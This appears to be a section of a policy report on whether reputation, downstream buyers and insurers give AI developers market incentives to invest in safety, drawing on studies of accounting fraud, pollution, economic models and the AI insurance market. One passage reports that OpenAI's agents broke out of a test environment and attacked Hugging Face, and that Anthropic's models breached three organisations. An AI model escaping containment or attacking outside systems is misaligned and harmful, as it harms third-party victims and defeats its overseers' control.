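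A race for market leadership can lower δ in this way. If a developer expects to lose its customers to a rival's next model whether or not it commits a breach, the threat of losing them deters it less. The race may also increase g, because the first company to release a new capability can win customers who then stay.

However, a race has this effect on only some companies. A developer that expects to win and keep its customers for years has a lot of future profit to protect. The incentive to cut corners is strongest for a developer that is behind and may not get another chance. A shared norm could therefore fail because a firm struggling to catch up breaks it, even if the leaders follow it.

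Developers that do not yet make a profit have another reason to discount the threat. If the $20 million a year began three years later than in the table, with δ at 0.9 and q at 0.5, the deterrent would fall from $90 million to about $66 million. This firm would still keep the norm, but by a much smaller margin.

Whatever the values of δ and q, the owners of a company cannot lose more than the company is worth. Suppose a company is worth $180 million and would gain $50 million from a breach with a 10% chance of causing an accident that destroys it. The owners expect to lose $18 million, which is less than the gain, so they go ahead if they care only about money. They would make the same choice whether the accident did $200 million of damage to other people or $200 billion. Once an accident is large enough to ruin a firm, reputation gives the firm no additional reason to avoid a larger one.

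### Accounting fraud

If the theory is right, firms caught deceiving the people they deal with should lose a lot of business. Accounting fraud is a natural test because a company that misstates its accounts misleads its investors, lenders and suppliers.

Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 enforcement actions that American federal authorities began between 1978 and 2002 over false accounts or inadequate accounting controls. They used an event study, which measures the unexpected change in a company's share price on days when news about it appears. On average, the news reduced a company's market value by 38%.

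Much of a fall like this could come from investors expecting fines and lawsuit settlements and correcting their estimate of the company's assets, rather than from damage to its reputation. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million, and investors value it at 1.5 times its assets, or $150 million. Its managers overstate those assets by $10 million, which raises its market value to $165 million. When the truth comes out, the value should drop by $15 million even if everyone trusts the company as much as before.

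Karpoff and colleagues estimated this correction by taking each company's largest asset write-off in any one year of the enforcement process and multiplying it by the typical ratio of market value to assets in the company's industry. They subtracted the correction and the legal penalties from the total loss and treated the rest as lost reputation. The necessary data existed for 384 companies.

| Source of the loss | Total for 384 companies ($ billion) |
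|---|---|
| Fines | 5.0 |
| Settlements of shareholder lawsuits | 8.6 |
| Correction of the inflated value | 37.4 |
| Lost reputation | 101.5 |
| All losses | 152.5 |

For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another $0.36 in legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation. The reputational loss was two-thirds of the total and more than seven times the legal penalties.

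The weakness of this method is that "lost reputation" includes everything the other categories leave out, such as the cost of new accounting controls or of managers' time spent on the investigation. But the estimate is so large that errors in the other categories are unlikely to overturn it. When Karpoff and colleagues assumed legal defence costs as large as all the fines and settlements combined, lost reputation still made up more than half of the total. They also checked whether the result came from companies that were failing anyway. Among the 194 companies that survived the whole process, lost reputation made up an even larger share, at 73%.

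Share prices fell by about 25% on the news that triggered the investigation, before the authorities had acted, and by another 9.6% when regulators first announced an enforcement action. This supports the case for private discipline, although American law requires listed companies to publish accounts in the first place. Nothing comparable requires an AI developer to give its customers a full record of its safety tests.

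Many companies misreported their accounts even though the penalty was this large. Managers may have done so because shareholders bore most of the loss, although separate work by Karpoff and colleagues shows that the individuals responsible also faced substantial penalties. Or they may have expected to get away with it. The number of enforcement actions was about 40% of the number of companies that restated their accounts, so if half of those restatements were innocent, the chance of being caught would be about 80%. The researchers call these figures very rough and say there is no solid information on the detection rate.

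Damage to reputation made up a larger share of the loss at companies that did research and development, and at those with many intangible assets. Karpoff and colleagues expected this because such companies depend heavily on promises that are hard to write into a contract. The statistical evidence is only moderately strong, but it suggests that an AI developer caught lying to its customers or investors would suffer large losses.

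### Pollution

Pollution mostly harms people who do not buy from the polluter. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost market value when they broke environmental laws, but the losses were about as large as the legal penalties. Companies that faced larger penalties lost more. Unlike accounting fraud, pollution seems to have cost companies little beyond what the law made them pay.

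The asset manager Mirova's *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* summarises a study of 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, which measured share prices over two days around the first press report. Prices fell by 1.69% on average when the first news was an allegation, and by 1.58% when it was a formal charge.

Information on fines was available for 148 of the violations. Among the cases with penalty data, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million, and the average cost of cleaning up or complying with the law was $93.6 million. Legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while share value fell by an average of only 0.62%, so none of the loss could be attributed to reputation. When the researchers left out cases that the press first reported at settlement, they attributed about a fifth of the loss to reputation, but that estimate was too imprecise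 to distinguish from zero.

Mirova notes that the cases came from a single newspaper and ended before social media and mainstream sustainable investing. Customers and investors might care more now. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, tested this by repeating the analysis on the original period and on more recent violations. Share prices fell less in the newer data, and the average reputational penalty was still statistically insignificant.

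Flammer (2013) gives more reason to think that attitudes have changed. She studied environmental news about all listed American companies from 1980 to 2009 and found that share prices fell after reports of harmful conduct, and that these falls grew larger over time. But the falls do not show whether investors sold because they expected customers to leave or because they expected heavier fines. Brady and colleagues offer better evidence on this because they separate legal penalties from the rest of the loss.

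### Does it matter who was harmed?

The obvious explanation for the contrast is that customers and investors punish a firm when its conduct suggests it might harm them too. A lender who learns that a borrower has falsified its accounts has good reason to charge more for the next loan, but a manufacturer that buys steel from a polluting mill has less reason to react, because the pollution doesn't affect the steel.

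But accounting fraud and pollution also involve different laws and often different industries, and false accounts bear directly on what a company's shares are worth. A better test would compare harm to customers with harm to outsiders under the same regulator and procedure.

*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) comes close to isolating the effect of lost reputation. It examines enforcement by Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange between 2001 and 2011, when the authorities said nothing in public until they had finished a case, then announced the misconduct and the penalty together. Shareholder lawsuits were also very rare in Britain. Lost reputation is much harder to isolate in the United States, where news of a case can emerge over several years and investors have to guess what the eventual penalties will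 be.

On average, reputational losses were almost nine times as large as the fines. They occurred only when the misconduct had hurt customers or investors. When it had hurt people who did not trade with the firm, as in cases of money laundering, the announcement had no effect on the share price. Armour and colleagues also ruled out that share prices fell only because investors expected the firm to lose profits by stopping the forbidden activity.

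The size of the reputational loss was unrelated to the size of the fine, so investors do not seem to have used the fine to judge how badly the firm had behaved. This strongly supports the explanation that the loss depends on who was harmed. It does not show that reputation works without the state, because the authorities investigated the firms and told the market what they had done.

The exact size of the effect is less certain. Armour and colleagues mention Haslem, Hutton and Smith's study of a large sample of corporate lawsuits, which found smaller reputational losses. They suggest the study may have included less serious misconduct. A VoxEU column presenting the British results concludes that legal penalties should be much greater when the victims are third parties. Reputation does little to deter misconduct in these cases, so almost all of the deterrence has to come from the law.

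### OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three other organisations. The victims were harmed as targets of an attack rather than as buyers of a model. The studies of pollution and money laundering suggest that the two developers would lose few customers as a result.

A polluting steel mill's customers do not bring its pollution into their own offices, but a company that buys an AI agent may give it access to its files and networks. If the agent broke out of a test environment at OpenAI, it might also misbehave inside a customer's systems. The attack on Hugging Face was therefore evidence of a risk to OpenAI's own customers. This should make the commercial damage larger than for a typical harm to third parties, especially among customers who let agents work with little supervision.

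Some customers could also have drawn the opposite conclusion. An agent that breaks into a well-defended system has shown that it is capable, and buyers who trust their own security may care more about that capability than about the circumstances in which the agent showed it.

OpenAI's largest partners have shown little public sign of punishing it. Microsoft and Amazon both sell GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released after the attack became public. OpenAI also stopped supplying Cursor, which suggests that it did not fear losing many customers, although it had other reasons for ending that contract.

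This is weak evidence about customers in general, because Microsoft is also a major investor in OpenAI. Smaller customers may have left without saying so, and others may leave only when their contracts come up for renewal.

Sales figures would also be hard to interpret. Deterrence depends on how much a developer sold compared with what it would have sold without the incident. Suppose its revenue would have grown from 100 to 130, but the incident reduced that total by a tenth, to 117. An observer who looked only at growth would conclude that customers did not care, when the company had lost a substantial amount of business. Reports of annualised revenue, which usually multiply a recent month's sales by twelve, have the same problem. When such a figure comes from unnamed sources, it is also hard to know exactly what it includes.

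The release of Astra further complicates the comparison, because new customers arriving for a better model could easily outnumber those who left over the attack. A similar developer with no incident would provide a baseline, but Anthropic disclosed its own breaches only two weeks after Hugging Face reported the attack. If customers became more wary of AI agents in general, both companies would have lost business, and comparing them would not show the loss.

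Researchers also could not repeat the event studies of accounting fraud, because OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange at the time of the attack. They could look at Microsoft's share price instead, but Microsoft sells so much else that ordinary daily movement might hide even a serious loss at OpenAI. Comparing renewal rates among customers of the same developer would be more promising. If customers who give agents access to their own systems left at a higher rate than those who use only a chatbot, that would be good evidence that the incident had changed their minds.

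Surveys of business buyers would be of limited use in predicting whether customers would leave after a breach, because a buyer can sincerely rank safety among its main concerns and still renew its contract if every alternative seems worse.

For now, the older studies are the best guide to which breaches customers will punish. If a developer trains on a law firm's confidential files after promising not to, the victim is a customer, and every other customer has reason to worry about its own files. If the developer skips a test of whether its model helps criminals write convincing fraudulent emails, the people who lose money may never have dealt with the developer, and the model works just as well for its customers. Fear of losing customers therefore gives the developer a strong reason to keep its promise to the law firm, but very little reason to run the test.

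## Who pays for safety when one model serves many firms

A developer that loses few customers over a breach may still gain from safety, because the businesses that build on its model may pay more for a safer one. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much safety this incentive produces and who pays for it.

In Tsoy's example, competing travel agencies all use one provider's language model to answer customers. The model lowers their costs, but it may give a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency then loses reputation or pays a penalty, while the provider loses nothing directly.

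### How the model works

The provider and the firms make their decisions in four steps:

1. The provider chooses how much to invest in safety, for example by training the model on more examples of questions it should not answer.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms compete for consumers by choosing how much to sell.

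Everyone looks ahead, so the provider invests knowing how its choice will affect the fees.

Let n be the provider's safety investment and k the firm's own, both counted in training examples. The firm ends up with a safety level of

k + n^ρ

where ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how well the provider's general training transfers to the firm's particular task. At ρ = 0.5, 100 of the provider's examples do as much for a travel agency as 10 of its own. But the provider's examples help every firm at once, and a firm's examples help only that firm.

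Accidents add b/(k + n^ρ)^β to the firm's cost per unit sold. Here b measures how much the firm suffers from insufficient training, and β how quickly more training helps. Each extra example prevents less harm than the one before, so the firm has a target level beyond which more training costs more than it saves:

target = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

λ is the cost of one of the firm's examples, and A is how much profit the firm loses when its unit cost rises. If the provider's work falls short of the target, the firm makes up the difference. If not, the firm adds nothing.

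The provider profits from safety through the fee it charges each firm. The fee gives the provider a share φ of the difference between the firm's profit with the model and its profit without it. A safer model saves the firm money, which raises the fee.

### Ten firms and one provider

Suppose there are 10 firms, φ and ρ are both 0.5, and a firm's example costs four times as much as the provider's. Each firm has a safety target of 50 and pays a flat subscription on top of the cost of running the model. These numbers are invented.

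At n = 100, one more example from the provider raises every firm's safety level by 0.05. Each firm can then do 0.05 less of its own work, which saves it 0.2 if the example costs the provider 1. The ten firms together save 2, and the provider collects half of that through higher fees. This only covers the cost of the example, so the provider stops there. The group as a whole would gain from more examples until n = 400, where one more saves the ten firms a total of 1, the same as it costs.

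| | Provider's own choice | Best for joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's investment (n) | 100 | 400 |
| Its value to each firm (√n) | 10 | 20 |
| What each firm adds | 40 | 30 |
| Safety level at each firm | 50 | 50 |
| Provider's spending | 99 | 399 |
| Spending by all ten firms | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| Total spending | 1,699 | 1,599 |

The provider's spending is one less than n because the first unit represents the model's safety before any extra training. In the right-hand column, the firms' target is fixed at 50.

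The provider invests a quarter of the amount that would maximize joint profit, but the travel agencies' customers are just as safe because the agencies make up the difference. This wastes money, since the agencies spend 400 to replace work that the provider could have done for 300. To tell whether a developer's underinvestment makes the finished products less safe, one therefore has to know whether the downstream firms compensate for it.

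The firms would gain if they could pay the provider to invest more in safety. If it raised its investment to 400, they would save 400 and pay 200 more in fees. The provider would spend an extra 300 to earn that 200, so it refuses. The firms could cover its loss of 100 and still come out ahead, but they negotiate one at a time, after the provider has already invested. Each firm would also rather let the others pay, since all of them get the safer model. A rule requiring the provider to invest 400 would raise the industry's total profit, but the provider would have reason to oppose it.

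### What competition does to the firms' spending

Even the firms' target of 50 is higher than the one they would choose together. When a travel agency reduces its accident costs, it can sell more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but they add nothing to the industry's total sales.

Tsoy describes how similar the firms' products are with a number γ, which is close to 0 for unrelated products and close to 1 for nearly identical ones. With m firms, the formulas make a single firm's incentive to cut accident costs larger than the industry's by a factor of

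(2 + γ(m − 2))/(2 − γ)

For ten firms and γ = 0.5, the factor is 4. If β is 1, the target grows with the square root of the incentive, so each firm aims for 50, although 25 would maximize joint profit.

Competition can also reduce safety, because it lowers what each firm earns, and a firm with less at stake invests less. In the same example, the target is about 81 when the products are almost unrelated, falls to 50 at γ = 0.5, and starts to rise again only when γ is about 0.9. Adding more firms also lowers the target. Klein and Leffler similarly argue that a firm without profits has nothing to lose.

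*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) gives a similar warning, based on an economic model of one AI provider and two competing downstream firms. Lower downstream prices reduce the firms' return on adapting the provider's AI well, so they may invest less in quality. In the economic model, policies that promote price competition help consumers only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while policies that promote competition on quality, such as action against misleading claims, always help them. If safety behaves like other aspects of quality, competition supports it best where buyers can compare how safe products are.

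"Overspending" here means spending more than would maximise the industry's profit. With ten firms and γ above about 0.42, spending also exceeds the level that is best for firms and consumers together, but that calculation leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. When Tsoy includes that harm, the best level of safety can rise or fall. It can fall because a safer model is cheaper to use, so firms sell more, and some accidents happen however much the model is trained.

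The type of fee also matters. Unlike a subscription, a fee per token (the unit of text that a model processes) raises the firm's cost of serving each additional customer, which makes the firm less competitive. The firm therefore resists a per-token fee more strongly, and the provider captures less of the value of its safety work. In the example, with γ at 0.5, the provider would invest about 66 instead of 100. This is discouraging because Qian and colleagues describe usage-based charges as the normal arrangement.

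### When the firms do not fill the gap

The firms' target depends on b, the accident costs they bear. Suppose they bear only a quarter of all accident costs because the rest falls on third parties who cannot make them pay. With β = 1, the target drops from 50 to 25. The provider still invests 100, each firm adds 15 instead of 40, and the safety level halves. The same problem that weakened reputation in the cases of pollution and money laundering therefore weakens this incentive too.

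*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) likewise concludes that firms that bear only part of the cost of failures do too little to check what AI systems do. It adds that firms also check too little because their checking produces tools and knowledge that help others. Tsoy leaves out this spillover by assuming that a firm's safety work benefits nobody else.

The effect of making the provider liable depends on whether the liability is new. Tsoy finds that if a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, fees rise and safety investment stays the same. Liability for harm that nobody previously paid for increases the incentive to invest, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which reduces investment. Investment therefore rises overall only if training can prevent enough of the harm.

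This result assumes that the provider and the firms can bargain over who bears the costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues from the standard economics of accident law that any party left without exposure will invest too little, and notes that contracts between firms do not cover the person harmed. Both arguments imply that someone in the chain must first owe that person compensation. Tsoy's model suggests that which firm pays matters less once someone does.

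Insurance can also keep accidents from affecting fees. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), a provider with no accountability spends as little as it can on safety when insurance covers all losses. A travel agency in that position would have no reason to pay extra for a safer model.

The number of firms matters for a different reason. With enough firms, the provider alone would determine how safe the products are. In the example, the provider's work is worth 10 to each firm when there are 10 firms and would be worth 50 if there were 50. By that point, if not sooner, it would meet the firms' target, and they would add nothing themselves. If the provider then spent too little, nobody would make up the difference.

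The firms' safety work may also be a poor substitute for the provider's. Tsoy assumes that extra training by the firms can only add safety. But according to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), adapting a model to a harmless task, such as solving maths problems, can break its safeguards. A travel agency that trained a model on its booking records might weaken protections the provider had paid for.

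### Why weak rules can backfire

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025), a provider again builds a general model and another firm adapts it, but a weak legal minimum for safety can make the product less safe. The two companies agree how to share revenue before either invests. Revenue rises in proportion to safety, and the cost of adding safety rises with the square of the amount added.

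Suppose the provider and the firm split revenue equally and every other constant in the model is 1. Without regulation, the provider brings safety to 0.25, the firm raises it to 0.5, and each earns a profit of 0.1875. Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49, slightly below that level. The provider can stop investing, because the firm must then supply the whole 0.49 or give up the product. The firm goes ahead for a profit of 0.0049, and the provider's profit rises to 0.245.

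Safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49 in this case, but a weaker rule can lower it further. By the same formulas, a minimum of 0.38 would bring safety down to 0.38. With a minimum of 0.375 or less, the provider would gain nothing by stopping, and safety would stay at 0.50. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any fixed split that gives both sides a share, some weak minimum reduces safety.

Tsoy finds no such effect. In the example with ten firms, a minimum below 50 changes nothing, and a minimum of 60 makes every firm add another 10 while the provider stays at 100. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and to their simpler treatment of competition and bargaining. Two assumptions seem to matter most:

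- **What the firm does if the provider cuts back.** In Laufer and colleagues' model, the firm adds 0.25 however much the provider has done. If the provider cuts back, the product becomes less safe and earns less, unless a legal minimum forces the firm to compensate. Tsoy's firms compensate up to their target anyway, so a lower minimum gives the provider nothing new to exploit.
- **When the parties agree on payment.** Laufer and colleagues' provider keeps its share of revenue even if it leaves the work to the firm. Tsoy's provider negotiates after investing, so it earns a lower fee if it has done less.

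A developer that renegotiates prices with each new model is closer to Tsoy's case, and one with a long-term revenue-sharing deal is closer to Laufer and colleagues'. The warning also applies to private norms, since the developer would respond the same way if an industry body strictly enforced the minimum. A code of conduct that bound only application makers could let developers do less on safety.

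Minimums for both parties work much better. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1, safety doubles and each side earns 0.25 instead of 0.1875. Neither would go that far alone, because each pays the full cost of its own work but receives only half the revenue. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation, which holds their partners to a bargain they would otherwise break. An enforceable contract might also hold both sides to the bargain.

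### How far the results carry over to real markets

Tsoy's main model has a single provider. Tsoy argues that adding rivals would lower fees but leave safety investment unchanged, as long as switching is costly. If switching were free, competition would drive the providers' profits to zero. Some evidence suggests that providers can charge more without losing much business. *State of AI* (2026), which analyses usage on the model marketplace OpenRouter, associates a 10% lower price with only about 0.5–0.7% more use. The comparison is across models that differ in many other ways, so it does not show how customers would respond if one provider raised its price to pay for safety.

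Firms also have to recognise a safer model before they will pay more for it. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared companies that host the same open-weight models. Companies that charged more tended to be faster, but their prices did not indicate the quality of their answers, which varied by task and over time. Safety is probably at least as hard to observe, and Tsoy's provider would have little reason to invest in it if firms could not judge a model's safety when they negotiated.

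The main model also treats the firms as alike. In practice, a firm that uses an AI model to check grammar needs much less safety than one that uses it to screen patients. According to Tsoy, allowing for such differences does not change the general pattern, but it makes the provider's choice harder to calculate.

The results on regulation assume perfect enforcement, with accurate audits and fines large enough to deter every violation. Audits under Gujarat's original system fell far short of this standard. Tsoy also warns that a very strict rule could lead firms to stop using the model or drive the provider out of the market.

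Tsoy's model covers errors that become steadily rarer with more training and that cost a firm little compared with its revenue. It excludes catastrophic harm. A travel agency would have no reason to pay the provider to prevent damage beyond what the agency is worth, because its owners cannot lose more than that.

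## Insurers and investors as a check on risk

An insurer pays for its clients' accidents, so it has a financial reason to make those clients safer. It can also demand information that a client's customers never see, because it may refuse to cover a firm that withholds it. An insurer could therefore act as a private safety regulator, even for a firm whose customers do not care about safety.

### How an insurer regulates

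Besides charging riskier clients more and demanding precautions, an insurer can inspect a client's operations or refuse to insure it at all.

An insurer's refusal to provide cover is most powerful when a firm cannot trade without it. In 2012 the United States and its European allies, rather than insurers themselves, decided to cut off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude. Nearly all major oil ports require this insurance, so the tankers could not unload, and Iran's exports fell sharply. The example comes from *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS.

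Inspection can also change behaviour. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites an American study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30% safer still.

However, insurance creates moral hazard, meaning that a client takes less care because someone else will pay. Cover reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. In the pollution studies that Trout reviews, cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes increased harm, while cover for rare disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced it. One likely reason is that, on a small policy, close inspection costs the insurer more than it saves. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

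### What makes a risk insurable

Insurers set premiums by estimating how often losses will occur and how large they will be. AI losses have ranged from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's mistake cost Air Canada to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to CSIS. Past losses may also be a poor predictor of losses from the next model.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that every new risk starts without loss data, and that attacking AI systems is a cheap way to test them. In the 1970s, insurers with very little data estimated that a nuclear plant would have a serious incident about once in 400 years of operation. This proved roughly right, whereas the estimate in the latest government report at the time was once in 20,000 years.

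Insurers also need losses that do not all happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will pay less than $20 million in more than 99 years out of 100. But if all the firms use the same AI model and a single fault would affect them all, there is a 1% chance that the insurer must pay $1 billion. The expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more capital.

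Firms want liability insurance only if someone can make them pay for harm. Insurance probably won't work without liability, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), a set of comments on a policy report. American law generally makes an AI developer liable only if it neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm, as Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains. AI is so new that few precautions are well established.

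The form of liability matters because an insurer can reduce claims by making accidents harder to prove. After some cyberattacks, insurers provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout contrasts this with workplace accidents, where insurers sent in inspectors and engineers once American law clearly made employers liable for injuries in the 1910s. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though much else changed in American factories over those years, so insurers probably caused only part of the decline.

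### A loss too large to insure

Suppose a developer worth $30 billion has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage to third parties. The expected cost is $100 million a year, which a large developer could afford as a premium. But an insurer would need 1,000 years of such premiums to pay one claim, and the accident could happen in the first year. Trout puts the upper limit of commercial insurance at about $20 billion, so the developer could not buy full cover at any price.

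The company's owners would not want full cover anyway. They can lose at most $30 billion, an expected loss of $30 million a year, so they would not pay $100 million a year to avoid it. A $20 billion policy would not help them either. It would cost at least $20 million a year and still leave $80 billion of claims, enough to ruin the company, so only the victims would benefit.

Now suppose the law requires the developer to buy the $20 billion policy, and a safety measure would halve the chance of the accident.

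| Who bears the loss | Share of the loss ($ billion) | Yearly value of halving the risk ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's owners | 30 | 15 |
| The insurer | 20 | 10 |
| Victims whom nobody compensates | 50 | 25 |
| Total | 100 | 50 |

If the insurer can verify the measure, it can lower the premium by $10 million. The developer would then spend up to $25 million a year on the measure, compared with $15 million without insurance. Moral hazard does not arise in this case, because the owners still lose everything if the accident happens. But the developer would reject a measure that cost $40 million, even though it would prevent $50 million in expected harm. If the insurer cannot tell whether the developer has taken the measure, the premium stays the same and the insurance adds no incentive.

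The largest AI developers may be valued at more than $100 billion, but much of that value consists of profits that investors expect. A disaster could wipe out those profits just when victims needed compensation.

Catastrophe bonds could raise more money than insurers can. In the version that AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes, investors put up the money in advance, and the developer pays them a regular return. If a defined catastrophe happens, the investors lose their money. Collecting the money in advance ensures that it is there, but Tomei and colleagues warn that the event that triggers payment may not match the losses people suffer.

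Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure these disasters instead and charge developers a compulsory fee for each training run. A government could pay a $100 billion claim. Trout recommends basing the fee on the computing used, which would discourage large training runs but do little to reward careful ones.

### What cyber insurance did for security

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to work out how to expand cyber insurance. It hoped that insurers would spread good security practices, as fire insurers had spread the use of sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025) that it did little to improve security.

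The evidence for this claim is the history of the cyber insurance market rather than a statistical comparison of companies. Insurers relied mainly on questionnaires, which could show that a client used multi-factor authentication but not that it had forgotten to turn it on for old accounts. Most insurers set premiums by revenue and industry, so a client that improved its security saved little. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise.

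*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (2019) draws on interviews with underwriters and documents that insurers filed with American regulators. It found that premiums depended on security, but that insurers often relied on clients' own reports of it. An insurer can check these reports after an attack and refuse to pay a client that exaggerated. However, the insurer pays for the check even when the client told the truth, so checking every report may not be worthwhile.

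*Cyber Insurance and Post-Breach Services* uses a mathematical model to compare the same firm with and without insurance. In most cases the insured firm does less to prevent an attack but more to limit the damage afterwards.

None of these three works measures whether insured companies suffered fewer attacks than similar uninsured ones. This comparison would be difficult because an attack may prompt a company to buy both insurance and better security. There is good evidence that insurers checked security poorly for years, but weaker evidence on whether insurance made security better or worse.

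Insurers may have improved since. According to Trout, they now scan clients' systems continuously and agree on several controls that every client must have. He also argues that crude premiums can help, because a company that pays more as it grows has a reason to limit risky activity. That is true, but such premiums give the company no reason to do the same activity more carefully.

### AI cover in 2026

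Most business policies neither explicitly include nor exclude AI losses, because insurers wrote them before companies used AI widely. The industry calls this "silent" cover. It accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risk, according to the broker Aon, quoted in *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Hindustan Times.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. The Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. A lawyer interviewed in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) said insurers were increasingly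 asking state regulators for permission to use these forms.

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed one that covers "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a company could lose its cover because of a plaintiff's allegation alone. But some insurers only want the option of excluding AI later. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to use its exclusion.

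Estimates of the share of requests that regulators approve vary widely. CSIS cites a press report of more than 80%, while *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' association Big I, gives just over 41%. The lower figure may be a share of all requests, including pending ones, since Big I also reports that regulators rejected fewer than 1%.

A blanket exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies, so it gives them no reason to meet a safety standard. It does remove moral hazard, because companies have to pay for their own accidents. Its strongest effect may be that cautious companies use less AI.

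CSIS also reproduces a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, which checks 14 kinds of AI loss against eight types of business insurance. It marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap in coverage, since a company needs only one policy to cover each kind of loss. Employment insurance, for example, covers discrimination by AI hiring tools.

Specialist insurers offer explicit AI cover, but the amounts are small.

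| Cover | What it pays for | Reported limit |
|---|---|---|
| Armilla AI | Poor performance, false outputs and regulatory violations | $25 million |
| Munich Re | Performance below an agreed level | $50 million |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Failures of AI agents | $50 million |
| OpenAI's own cover, arranged by Aon | Emerging AI risks | $300 million |

Specialist cover usually comes with some scrutiny. Munich Re and its client agree on a measurable target, such as an error rate, and the policy pays if the model misses it. Beazley, an insurer at Lloyd's of London, asks structured questions about how a client governs its AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company sells insurance alongside its own standard for AI agents. Insurers often run simulations to estimate a system's failure rate, and Hindustan Times calls this a de facto audit. These tests work better for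 frequent, measurable errors than for rare disasters.

Cowbell plans to give smaller companies another option from January 2027, with cover for AI agents that exceed their authority or expose data, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

Most premiums for specialist cover are not public. In a Geneva Association survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. The survey shows demand for this cover, but not what insurers charge for it.

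Frontier developers cannot buy nearly enough cover. Anthropic's copyright settlement alone, which it agreed to pay from its own funds, was five times OpenAI's reported coverage limit. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, says the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. A $300 million policy also gives the insurer little reason to worry about catastrophes. In the earlier example, halving the chance of the disaster would save this insurer only $150,000 a year.

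The Hugging Face attack shows that the insurer that pays for one accident may not be the one that could prevent the next. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the British law firm Stewarts, concludes that a victim's ordinary cyber policy may well cover an attack by an AI agent, but that the developer's cyber policy would not automatically cover the developer's liability. If the victim's insurer pays and never recovers the money from the developer, the developer's insurer has no reason to raise the developer's premium.

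### Letting insurers choose the auditors

The Institute for Law & AI proposes mandatory insurance as an alternative to licensed auditors whom developers choose and pay. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers. Connecticut has enacted a pilot scheme with up to five approved verifiers.

With mandatory insurance, the insurer would assess the developer or choose an auditor to do it. As in the Gujarat experiment, the firm being audited would no longer choose its auditor. The insurer would have good reason to avoid lenient auditors, because it could have to pay a large claim if an auditor overlooked a danger.

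Trout favours a narrow insurance mandate that would require only the major frontier developers to buy cover, with high limits and only for catastrophes. The law would also ban pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives, which would let the developer choose its own auditor again.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to repeat the mistakes of cyber insurers. Assessing an AI system takes expensive expertise, and an insurer competing for clients has reason to economise on it. A strict insurer could also lose business to a lenient one.

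Trout proposes a single specialised insurer for the whole industry. It would have no rival to undercut it, and it would keep more of the savings from its safety research. He would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its clients, like the one that insures American nuclear operators. But this would partly restore the conflict of interest, because developers would own the insurer that assessed them.

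Trout replies that no single developer would control the mutual's board, and that members would want to stop one another from causing a disaster that ruined the whole industry's reputation. This guards well against one reckless member, but only weakly against lax standards that suit them all. Trout warns that a monopoly insurer may try to keep standards low where courts judge negligence by industry practice. He therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm even if it followed that practice.

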